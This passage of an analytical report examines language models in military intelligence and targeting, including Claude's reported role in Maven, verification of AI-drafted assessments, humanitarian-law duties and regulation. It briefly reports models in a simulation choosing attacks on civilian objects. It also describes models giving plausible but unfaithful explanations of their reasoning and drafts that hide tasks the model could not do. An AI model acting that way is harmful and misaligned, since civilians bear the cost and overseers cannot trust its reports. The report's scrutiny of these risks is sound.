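It is also harder for investigators to establish the reasoning behind an assessment if a model wrote it. War on the Rocks points out that a review of an erroneous American strike in Kabul in 2021 reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. With a model, investigators can read the draft and any record of the documents the model received. They can also ask the model for its reasons, but it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the original text.

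### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The best-known example of a language model in targeting work is Anthropic's Claude, which ran inside Maven during the war on Iran. Palantir's documentation lists generative AI among Maven's six basic capabilities, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* But most of what is known about Claude's part in the war comes from unnamed sources.

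*Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (The News International, 2026), a reprint, reports that two people told the Washington Post that military planners used Claude with Maven every day across most of the armed forces. Reece (2026) quoted a passage on his blog in which two people also said that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of uses, which includes intelligence assessments and simulated battles as well as target identification.

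Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. Drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it says Claude is a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other components work together and doesn't directly recommend targets. The two accounts may be compatible. If an officer asks in plain English for the ten most important radar stations, other software may calculate the ranking and Claude may only put it into words. The officer might not be able to tell which of them produced the ranking.

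Officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command, according to a source in a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reprinted as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir had demonstrated Maven to the source earlier in the year.

The evidence that Claude drafted legal justifications is weaker. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* cites Military Times for the claim that Maven automatically drafts a legal justification for each strike. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Both claims are about Palantir's system, and neither identifies Claude as the part that does this. A language model would be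 the obvious choice for writing such text, but that is an inference.

The two claims also differ in substance, since only an evaluation can go against a strike. A lawyer who receives a drafted justification starts with the case for attacking. A draft for the building in Minab would presumably have repeated the database's military classification.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on American television that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. If the two weeks were ten eight-hour working days, planning time per strike would have fallen from four person-hours to about 14 seconds. The planner can't read the sources in that time, though other people may still vet the targets separately.

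In October 2026, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on their use. Sankar said that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia had taken over without disrupting operations. The lack of disruption doesn't show that the new models write the same assessments as the old one.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) suggests how much the choice of model can matter. In its experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 chose military actions for the countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three models attacked civilian objects, but LLaMA averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini. The models also became more tolerant of civilian harm as a crisis went on, with the average simulated casualty value rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

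These models are now old, nobody had adapted them for military use, and no person reviewed their choices. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what Maven's current models would recommend. But an almost fourfold difference between two models in the same exercise is a good reason to repeat every test when an agency replaces a model.

### A true citation that doesn't support its claim

Suppose the model's page on the freight broker contains this invented paragraph:

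> The broker very likely arranges explosives deliveries through the warehouse near the port. On 3 May he told the warehouse manager to keep the back room clear for Thursday (message 14). A lorry carrying detonators reached the warehouse that Thursday (port log, 7 May).

Both documents exist. The port log shows that a lorry carrying forty cases of detonators left the port that Thursday, but it lists a quarry as the recipient and doesn't mention the warehouse. The citation has the right document, date and cargo but doesn't support the claim that the lorry reached the warehouse. Software that checked only whether the log existed and mentioned detonators would accept the citation. An analyst who opened the log would probably see the problem within a minute.

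The mistake in message 14 is harder to find. The model summarised the message correctly, but the file names the broker as the sender only because an earlier model attributed another man's phone to him. An analyst who opens the message will see the same wrong name and may become more confident. To find the mistake, she needs the call records behind the phone match.

The paragraph also omits a message the warehouse manager sent to a colleague on the Friday, saying that the carpets had arrived. No citation points to it, so the analyst will find it only if she searches the manager's correspondence herself. She would therefore find only one of the three faults by opening every cited document.

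Even checking citations takes time. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI and publicly available information, mentions a system with 96 percent citation accuracy. If each citation independently has a 4 percent chance of being wrong, a report with 25 citations has a 64 percent chance of containing at least one bad one. If exactly one is bad, a reviewer who opens five at random has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Opening all 25 at two minutes each would take 50 minutes. Starting with the citations that support the main conclusion is usually better, and in the broker's case there are only two.

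The same review distinguishes drafting a report from producing verified intelligence. A verified report must let readers trace every claim to a source, state confidence that matches the evidence, and disclose disagreements between sources. An analyst must also check it for errors and for material planted by an adversary. None of the studies in the review demonstrated a system that met this whole standard. Many of the models they tested are now out of date, but better writing alone wouldn't meet the standard, because it requires an analyst's check.

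### The American analytic standards as a checklist

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, already has rules for what their assessments should contain, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). An agency can hold a model's draft to the same nine "tradecraft" standards as an analyst's.

| Standard | What a reviewer can check in the text | What else the reviewer needs |
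|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | Whether the draft describes them | The source documents |
| Express and explain uncertainty | Whether it uses the approved terms and gives reasons | The evidence, and results from earlier judgements |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | Whether it labels each one | The sources, to confirm that they contain the "information" |
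| Analyse alternatives | Which alternatives it discusses | Uncited material and knowledge of the subject |
| Be relevant to the customer | Whether it discusses implications | Knowledge of what the customer must decide |
| Argue clearly and logically | Whether the conclusion follows and the draft is consistent | Contrary evidence that it omits |
| Explain changes from earlier judgements | Whether it mentions any | The earlier reports |
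| Make accurate judgements | Whether they are precise enough to be proved wrong | The sources and later events |
| Use visual information where appropriate | Whether maps and charts are clear | The data behind them |

A reviewer can't fully check any of the nine standards from the text alone. The paragraph about the broker would pass most of the checks in the middle column if the model added two alternatives, a description of its sources and a sentence on what the delivery means for the port. Language models are good at writing this kind of text, so a reviewer who only checks it against the standards would often approve analysis that is well presented but wrong.

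ODNI's companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, helps with the first standard. It requires descriptions of intelligence sources to come from the source documents, and an analyst who substantially changes a description must say so and explain why. According to *Show Your Work*, pangearesearch's guide to the rules, every judgement that depends on a source also needs a numbered citation. A model can follow the citation rule and still cite the port log for something the log doesn't contain.

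The second standard ties words to probabilities. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. The directive also forbids combining a likelihood with a confidence level in one sentence, as in "we have high confidence that he very likely arranges deliveries". A reviewer can easily see whether a draft uses these terms and avoids such combinations, but she can't tell from the draft alone whether the broker's guilt is 90 percent likely or 60 percent likely.

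An agency can find out whether a model generally overstates probabilities by comparing many of its judgements with what happened. Of 100 judgements marked "very likely", between 80 and 95 should prove correct. If only 65 do, analysts should read the model's "very likely" as "likely". However, an agency often never learns whether a judgement was correct.

Analysts aren't consistent either. The National Intelligence University found that analysts and their agencies applied confidence levels differently because the directive hadn't defined them. But an agency can test a model more thoroughly, by running it on 1,000 closed cases in an afternoon, which is more than any analyst would have time for.

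A list of alternatives can make a draft look more thorough than it is. The model might suggest that the broker doesn't know what is in the cargo, or that he works for the police, but omit the possibility that the second phone isn't his. The standards partly address this by requiring a draft to state any assumptions its argument depends on and the consequences if they are wrong. If a draft met this requirement, the analyst would see that the case against the broker depends on the phone match, and she would know to check that first.

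Some experimental evidence supports concentrating on assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared ways of getting people to think harder about AI-written work. Participants prompted about assumptions judged the work most accurately, and those given "what if" prompts did worst, slightly behind people with no prompts. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant, so the ranking is only suggestive.

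The directive also requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. A reviewer can look for loaded language, but a model's conclusion may also depend on how the question was asked. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen leading models on artificial data with a known correct answer. The models that most often answered neutral questions correctly were often the easiest to push towards a different conclusion.

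In the explosives case, a manager might ask the model to "assess whether the broker supplies the group" or to "set out how the broker supplies the group". The second request could produce a confident page with no sign of the pressure, so the reviewer needs to see the request as well as the sources. She could also have the model use the same messages to write the strongest case for the broker's innocence. If that page is just as convincing, she should doubt the first one.

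### How well readers notice problems

Citing sources seems to help people judge what a model writes. In a preregistered experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictional model called Theta. Explanations made them more likely to rely on the answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to rely on right answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones.

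*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a later review, concludes from this experiment that making an answer easier to check is different from making it seem more authoritative or complete. An intelligence assessment may do both, because its citations can make it easier to check and the explanation that makes up most of it can make it seem more authoritative or complete. An analyst who never opens the sources might be affected only by the explanation.

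The experiment also found that people followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but they probably also contradict themselves less, so the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

Readers may need to be most careful with hard questions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* describes an evaluation in which models sorted material, searched it in depth and drafted reports on cyber threats. The models could produce structured drafts in the first two stages, but none wrote reports good enough for analysts to accept when the task was to identify who was behind a complex threat or to analyse its technical infrastructure. The broker's case is similar because it also depends on linking activity to a person through indirect traces.

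A draft may also omit the fact that the model couldn't do part of the task. Suppose the model on the broker's case can't open the call records and drafts its page without them. ODNI's standards require analysts to identify critical gaps in information, but a reviewer can't see this gap from the draft. The reviewer could find it in a log of the files the model tried to open.

### Finding what an analyst missed

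Models can also improve an analyst's reasoning. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that compares rival judgements against the same evidence. In a demonstration, an analyst used five public assessments of the supply chain for rare-earth magnets, including two by congressional auditors and one by RAND, an American research organisation. The tool listed each piece of evidence in a table and marked whether it supported or contradicted each of two opposing judgements.

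Neither judgement had much support, and most of the evidence didn't help to choose between them because it fitted both. An analyst who started with one judgement could easily have collected the same facts and thought they confirmed it. In the broker's case, "he often visits the port" would fit an arms supplier and an honest freight broker equally well. The demonstration shows how the tool can help, but it wasn't a trial and doesn't show how often analysts would benefit.

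Intelligence agencies have published very little about trials with their own analysts. In the small experiment by Nitzl and colleagues, people with an AI tool wrote better assessments of a gas attack. But *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) found that financial analysts' forecasts became less accurate after they started using an AI platform. The researchers found no evidence that poorer information or a lack of human review caused the decline, and accuracy fell no more in reports that came out faster. They concluded that the analysts probably had more material than they could process. They reached this explanation by ruling out others, and company earnings differ from arms smuggling, but it suggests that giving an analyst twelve alternatives could be worse than giving her two good ones.

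An American programme called REASON has tried to help analysts without writing for them. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, announced it in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) and planned to run it for nearly four years. The announcement cited the case of "Curveball", a source who invented virtually all the American intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never heard that he was a fabricator.

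IARPA's programme page, *REASON*, describes software that comments on a draft the analyst has written, much like a grammar checker. The software suggests evidence the analyst hasn't considered, including contrary evidence, and indicates which alternative explanation has the strongest support. With the Curveball reports, it might have pointed out that many apparently separate claims came from one man. An independent team was to test whether the suggestions led to better reports, but IARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

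This arrangement partly addresses Klonowska's objection that nobody can separate a person's judgement from the machine's influence, because the analyst writes down her own view before the software comments. She can reject a suggestion and keep her draft. But she may take a lack of comments as a sign that the draft is sound, much as some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If the software searches only messages labelled with the broker's name, it will not comment on the man who really owns the second phone.

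## Legal duties and responsibility of those who rely on the analysis

Suppose a commander reads the language model's page on the freight broker and orders an attack on the warehouse near the port. The second phone belongs to someone else, the warehouse holds only carpets, and four workers die. The commander has made a terrible mistake, but whether the commander has broken the law depends largely on what the people who planned the attack did beforehand to check whether the page was right.

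### Distinction, proportionality and verification

International humanitarian law imposes three main duties on attackers. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. Queguiner lists these precautions from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

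An army must meet all three. It may not target a carpet warehouse, even an empty one. It may target an arms depot, but not if the explosion would kill a whole street of families for a small military gain.

Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, but the duty to verify probably binds them anyway as customary law, according to Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*. The duty applies only to attacks in armed conflict, so a watch list or a minister's briefing falls mainly under other law, such as human rights law.

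An army must never deliberately attack civilians, whatever the military disadvantage, but its duty to verify targets extends only to what is "feasible". States understood this to mean what is practicable, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf concludes that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or targets that escape.

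Wolf gives the example of a slower method of calculation that would halve a system's false positives. If two in ten of the people the system classifies as targets are civilians, the change spares 100 civilians for every 1,000 people classified as targets. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it spares five. An army may therefore have to accept the delay in the first case but may lawfully refuse it in the second.

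Most legal writing on decision support has focused on the person who approves the output. Wolf argues that the duty also covers earlier choices, including whether to use AI at all, which features the software looks for and how high to set the threshold. These choices matter because the software often can't detect what makes someone a lawful target. It may detect, for example, that a man changes phones often, which is at most a sign that he belongs to an armed group.

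The duty also covers identifying targets. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook it for another building. A committee that reviewed NATO's campaign for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system". On that view, a commander can't just wait for intelligence to arrive and trust it.

### What a reasonable commander would do

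The law judges targeting decisions by what a "reasonable commander" would have done. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes this as a trained and competent commander acting in good faith, in similar conditions and with the information known at the time. The attack on the carpet warehouse could therefore be lawful if the commander had good grounds for believing that it held explosives.

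Those grounds come mostly from analysts. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision needs a fair evaluation of the evidence, which analysts should be able to provide if they follow analytic standards like the American ones. A page that calls the broker's guilt "very likely" without mentioning the phone match isn't a fair evaluation. An investigator who considers only that page may still think the commander acted reasonably.

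Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the reports from Gaza to argue that software now helps identify, select and nominate targets. This can limit people's role in legally significant decisions, or even exclude them. If so, judging only the last person's decision would miss much of what went wrong.

AI advice can also influence the commander's own judgement. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which a first figure pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose software predicts five civilian deaths, and the commander then learns that a clinic has opened next to the target. The commander might raise the estimate to eight, when someone starting afresh would have said twenty.

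Uncertainty in casualty estimates matters more when armed forces use numerical limits. Some use a casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without approval from a higher level. With a cut-off of ten, a strike expected to kill eleven civilians needs higher approval and one expected to kill nine does not, although no model can reliably tell the two apart. A cut-off can help send the worst cases to senior officers, but it doesn't settle whether a strike is lawful, because nine deaths may be excessive for a minor target.

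Dorsey also expects commanders who keep following AI recommendations to lose the ability to make these judgements themselves. The study she cites concerns AI-assisted design, so it is weak evidence about commanders. But if most commanders did come to rely on the software, this would create a legal difficulty, because a court that compared one of them with the others would find nothing unusual.

A faster pace could lower the standard in the same way. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports that American forces attacked about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or 52 an hour, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour. They fear that once such a pace seems normal, lawyers will treat fewer checks as feasible and more civilian deaths as reasonable mistakes. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that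 deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is sound when commanders chose the pace, but not when they have to respond to an incoming missile.

AI could also raise the standard. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites his earlier argument that constant care includes trying to use new technology to give planners better information. If software can compare old and new satellite images of 1,000 sites overnight, a commander can no longer claim that the comparison would take too long. The Americans had such software in Minab, so a reasonable commander might have had to use it on every building on the list.

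### Whether a known error rate makes attacks unlawful

Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel broke the law by relying on software that was reportedly wrong about one person in ten. Their argument takes only a few sentences. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. In about 10 percent of cases, the software marked people who had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.
2. The army knew this and attacked people on the list without a check that would have removed most of the errors.
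3. It was therefore virtually certain, and not just possible, that some attacks would be aimed at people who were not lawful targets.
4. An army that goes ahead with this knowledge accepts those attacks.
5. Accepting them violates the rules on distinction and proportionality.
6. Israel is therefore responsible as a state, and the individuals involved are criminally responsible if their conduct amounts to a war crime.

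The phrase "virtually certain" matters for the last step because the war crimes in question require intention or knowledge, and carelessness is generally not enough.

The IDF disputes the reports behind the first two premises. Even if they are true, the third proves less than it seems to. If each attack independently has a probability e of being aimed at the wrong person, the chance of at least one such mistake in n attacks is:

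1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each attack has a 10 percent chance of error, the chance of at least one error reaches 99 percent after 44 attacks. At 1 percent it takes 459 attacks, and at 0.1 percent about 4,600. Any army that fights long enough is therefore virtually certain to make such an error, even if it uses no AI. If this near certainty were enough for a violation, every large campaign would become unlawful once its commanders learned that their analysts were fallible.

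The usual view among lawyers, as described in an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, is that the law allows mistakes if they are reasonable. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) reject a single level of certainty that every attack must reach, partly because armed forces don't work that way.

Wolf takes a middle position. If a system has an extremely high rate of false positives and reviewers don't correct it, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful however burdensome the alternatives are. Below that level, an army has to consider which further checks are feasible. Wolf doesn't specify the level, but makes clear that the relevant rate is the one left after review. If one name in ten on a list is wrong, about 3 percent of the remaining names will be wrong if reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors, and about 8 percent if they catch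 20 percent.

The case against Israel is stronger if it rests on the duty to verify rather than on error rates, because nobody then has to show that a mistake was virtually certain. Amoroso and colleagues make both arguments. The most common reported mistake was misidentifying who was using a phone. If officers could have checked this, and the army told them it was unnecessary, then the army omitted a feasible precaution for everyone on the list, including those who really were militants.

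The army's best defence would be that junior militants weren't worth an intelligence officer's time, as Abraham's source said. Under Wolf's test, the army would have to weigh that time against the number of civilians that checking would have saved, which could be in the thousands if the 10 percent rate held for the whole list. The low value of each target also counts against the army, because it would lose little by letting a junior militant escape for a few days.

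Defenders of such systems reply that people working without AI also make mistakes. This is relevant because Wolf treats the choice of method as a precaution in itself and sees no inherent reason for AI to produce more false positives. If analysts working alone would have been wrong 15 percent of the time, using them instead would have put more civilians at risk for each target chosen.

Woodcock and Dorsey object that people and AI systems produce the results together, so comparing one with the other is misleading. Bo (2025) rejects a similar comparison of errors by people and autonomous weapons. A fairer test would compare analysts working alone with analysts using the system, each at their usual pace, and measure both the total number of mistakes and the error rate. Even if the analysts with AI did better, the army would have shown only that it chose the better of two methods, when it could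 have used the software and also checked the phones.

Woodcock and Dorsey point out that the law considers what a commander should have known, as well as what the commander did know. Wolf lists measuring the false-positive rate as the first precaution in choosing what the software looks for. Refusing to test the software would therefore be a failure in its own right, even though the army wouldn't know the error rate.

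### Dividing responsibility

Several people contributed to the attack on the carpet warehouse. A supplier sold the model that attributed both phones to the broker. The official in charge of the phone records knew that the company reassigned old numbers but hadn't warned anyone. The analyst approved the page without opening the call records, and the commander gave the order. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, consider a similar case where a suspected weapons cache turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. They ask whether criminal responsibility lies with programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders or their superiors.

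The state's responsibility is the simplest to establish, though it doesn't punish any individual. A state is responsible for both its armed forces and its intelligence agencies, so it can't avoid responsibility by showing that one office knew about the reassigned numbers and another ordered the attack.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what each person knew. The records official knew about the numbers but not the attack, and the commander knew about the attack but not the numbers. Perhaps neither committed a crime, even though together they knew enough to prevent the deaths.

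Something similar may have happened in Minab. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a Sky documentary that interviewed a former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. He said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but analysts routinely warned of records that had gone unreviewed for years, and their leaders considered this acceptable. If he is right, the danger was well known inside the agency. Woodcock and Dorsey infer that the commanders should have known too. The reported warnings to re-verify old intelligence support this inference, but a court would need to establish which commanders received them.

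Blanchard and Bruun call this the "many hands" problem, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Decision support may make it worse, because an AI output from an early phase of targeting can influence an attack much later, when nobody remembers where the information came from. They suggest borrowing remedies from the weapons debate, such as clear chains of command and records that investigators can follow.

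Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, so it doesn't directly bind a company that only sells software. The company may be liable under its contract, and its staff could in principle be criminally liable if they knowingly helped to commit a war crime. An army that wants more from a supplier, such as a warning whenever a record is out of date, has to put that in the contract.

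The analyst who approved the page is the easiest person to blame, because the log contains her name and the time. Whether she deserves the blame depends on what she could have done. If she had two hours and a link to the call records and didn't open them, she failed at her job. If her superiors gave her three minutes and no access to the records, she could do almost nothing to verify the target, but they could have given her enough time and access to check. The duty to do everything feasible should therefore weigh more heavily on them, though an investigator may not find their decision in any log.

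An inquiry can hide this difference by attributing an attack to "human error". According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an internal American report blamed human error for the Minab strike and denied that technology had caused the misidentification. The post says investigators probably can't separate human error from technological error, because AI systems affect how people process intelligence and make decisions. "Human error" could also refer to the analyst who didn't update the database, the officials who accepted old records or the commanders who allowed only a few days for the checks.

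### Whether decision-support software needs a weapons review

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare must first determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An autonomous munition clearly needs such a review. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision support does, and say that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

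The ICRC reportedly wants legal reviews to cover two kinds of software. It regards software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences how armed forces use their weapons as a method of warfare. There is good reason to review the second kind as well as the weapons themselves, because a system like Lavender can affect who dies at least as much as the choice of bomb does.

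Weather forecasts, maps and spreadsheets also influence how armed forces use weapons. If they all needed a review, lawyers would have less time for the most dangerous systems. A state could limit the duty of review to software that nominates targets, identifies them or estimates civilian harm. This would exclude translation software, even though a mistranslated message can also put a building on a target list.

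Reviewers would also have to decide what they were approving. A bomb of a given type has roughly the same effects from one year to the next, but an AI system's output can change when people adjust its settings or replace a model. The ranking model in the explosives case flagged 12 people at one threshold and 40 at another, and the Pentagon replaced the language model inside Maven while the system was in use. A review of the software alone would also have missed the outdated entry for the school in Minab, because the mistake was in the data. A useful review would have to cover the data, the permitted settings and the time people have to check the output, and reviewers would have to repeat it after any major change.

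Even if a state decides that its software doesn't need a review under Article 36, its commanders must still verify each target under Article 57. They can't judge which extra checks are worth the delay unless someone has measured how often the software is wrong. A review before the software enters service would be a good time to measure this.

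## What governments and AI suppliers require

The law of war requires commanders to verify their targets, but it doesn't specify how to check a recommendation from software. Governments and AI suppliers have begun to write more detailed rules. Most of the detail concerns autonomous weapons, and the texts that also cover analytic AI tend to be voluntary or very general.

### The UN weapons talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be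 binding.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible.

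Even a binding agreement would probably leave out most analytic AI. The talks are about weapons that can attack without anyone's approval, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A target list that an officer must approve falls outside that description, however little time the officer has to review it.

### Voluntary declarations

Three texts cover military AI in general, so they apply to decision support as well as weapons. The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. A Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit produced a "Blueprint for Action" in September 2024. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. None of the three is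 legally binding.

The Political Declaration has the most specific clause on human review. Under it, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, whose own training did not properly cover the system's mistakes. It would have helped much less in Gaza, where the officer called B. knew that his check was worthless, or in Minab, where the reviewers needed newer information. A state can comply with the clause and still give a well-trained analyst only three minutes to review an outdated file.

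### Whether to add decision support to the talks

In June 2025, when Blanchard and Bruun published their comparison for SIPRI, no international forum was dedicated to regulating decision support. They wrote that states could add it to the weapons talks, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach.

If AI decision support were added to the weapons talks, delegates who have spent a decade studying how people work with automated targeting could apply what they know immediately, without paying for a new forum. But the talks are deliberately neutral about technology, and some definitions of an autonomous weapon include landmines. Delegates might therefore neglect problems specific to AI, along with lessons from its use in hospitals and policing. They would also face a much wider subject, since decision support includes supply planning and conflict forecasting. Discussing only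 the systems most like weapons would leave out most of that subject, but trying to cover all of it might keep delegates from ever getting to the details.

A separate process, perhaps a new forum or a working group within an existing one, could deal with surveillance and data collection and borrow from the rules for civilian AI. States would first have to agree on what it should cover, which takes time and money, and they might end up with two contradictory sets of rules. A Patriot battery, for example, could come under one set in automatic mode and the other in semi-automatic mode.

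If states adopted no specific approach to decision support, they would treat it as one part of the general discussion of military AI. This is the most flexible option and avoids arguments about which category a system belongs to. Blanchard and Bruun expect it to produce fairly high-level principles without detailed measures against particular risks. Such principles would be unlikely to specify, for instance, how much evidence a reviewer must see.

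Blanchard and Bruun think that the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these options. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, and leave the choice to what states are willing to support. The result in Geneva makes the first option harder to recommend, because the experts have only two years and another disputed subject would give opponents one more reason to withhold consent. But if a treaty leaves out decision support and covers only weapons that attack without human approval, an army can escape it by adding an officer who approves everything. A separate group working alongside the experts could try to close that gap without delaying them, though the same governments might well block its conclusions.

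### American rules for weapons

The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war. Unless an exception applies, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

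The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition does not depend on how the operator selected them. A missile that hits the building at the coordinates an operator enters is semi-autonomous whether the operator studied the building for a week or copied the coordinates from the top of a list ranked by software.

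*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that connects the steps of an attack as a weapon system in its own right. A target-nomination system might then need the same senior approval as an autonomous munition. It would be hard to decide where such a system begins. The database that listed the school in Minab as a naval facility was arguably part of one, but few people would think of a database from the 1980s as a weapon.

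The 2023 directive may already have changed, because the deadline for updating it passed in early September 2026. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year afterwards. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat, warned against any revision that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

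Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because policy requires a person to select their targets. If a change of wording removed that requirement, the military could presumably use them as autonomous weapons immediately, without building anything new.

### American rules for analysis

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine covers analysis, and a revision approved in April 2026 anticipates a smaller role for people. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, a new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also calls for "unambiguous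 ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. Another passage tells the military to avoid relying too much on AI outputs without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. This doesn't contradict the doctrine, which describes the future. But the promise of a human in the loop covers only critical decisions, and an official could reasonably regard the order to attack as critical and the ranking of 1,000 possible targets as preparation.

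The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, adopted on 9 January 2026, requires suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use", Liang reports. Any limit stricter than the law would then have to come from the government itself. Liang adds that the strategy implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09 and report every year until 2029 on its lethal autonomous weapons. Neither requirement covers software that only recommends targets.

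The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security barred intelligence agencies from disseminating analysis based solely on AI outputs unless they clearly warned the reader. A minister who sees such a warning can ask for a second opinion, but the rule didn't require anyone to check the analysis before it was disseminated. Trump's 2026 memorandum covers many of the same subjects, so the rule may no longer apply. The older analytic standards described earlier set requirements for the finished text, whoever or whatever wrote it.

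### Britain and the European Union

The British defence ministry's promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" is also about weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Even that promise may be under review, as 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* briefly mentions a Financial Times report that Britain might let AI choose targets in war.

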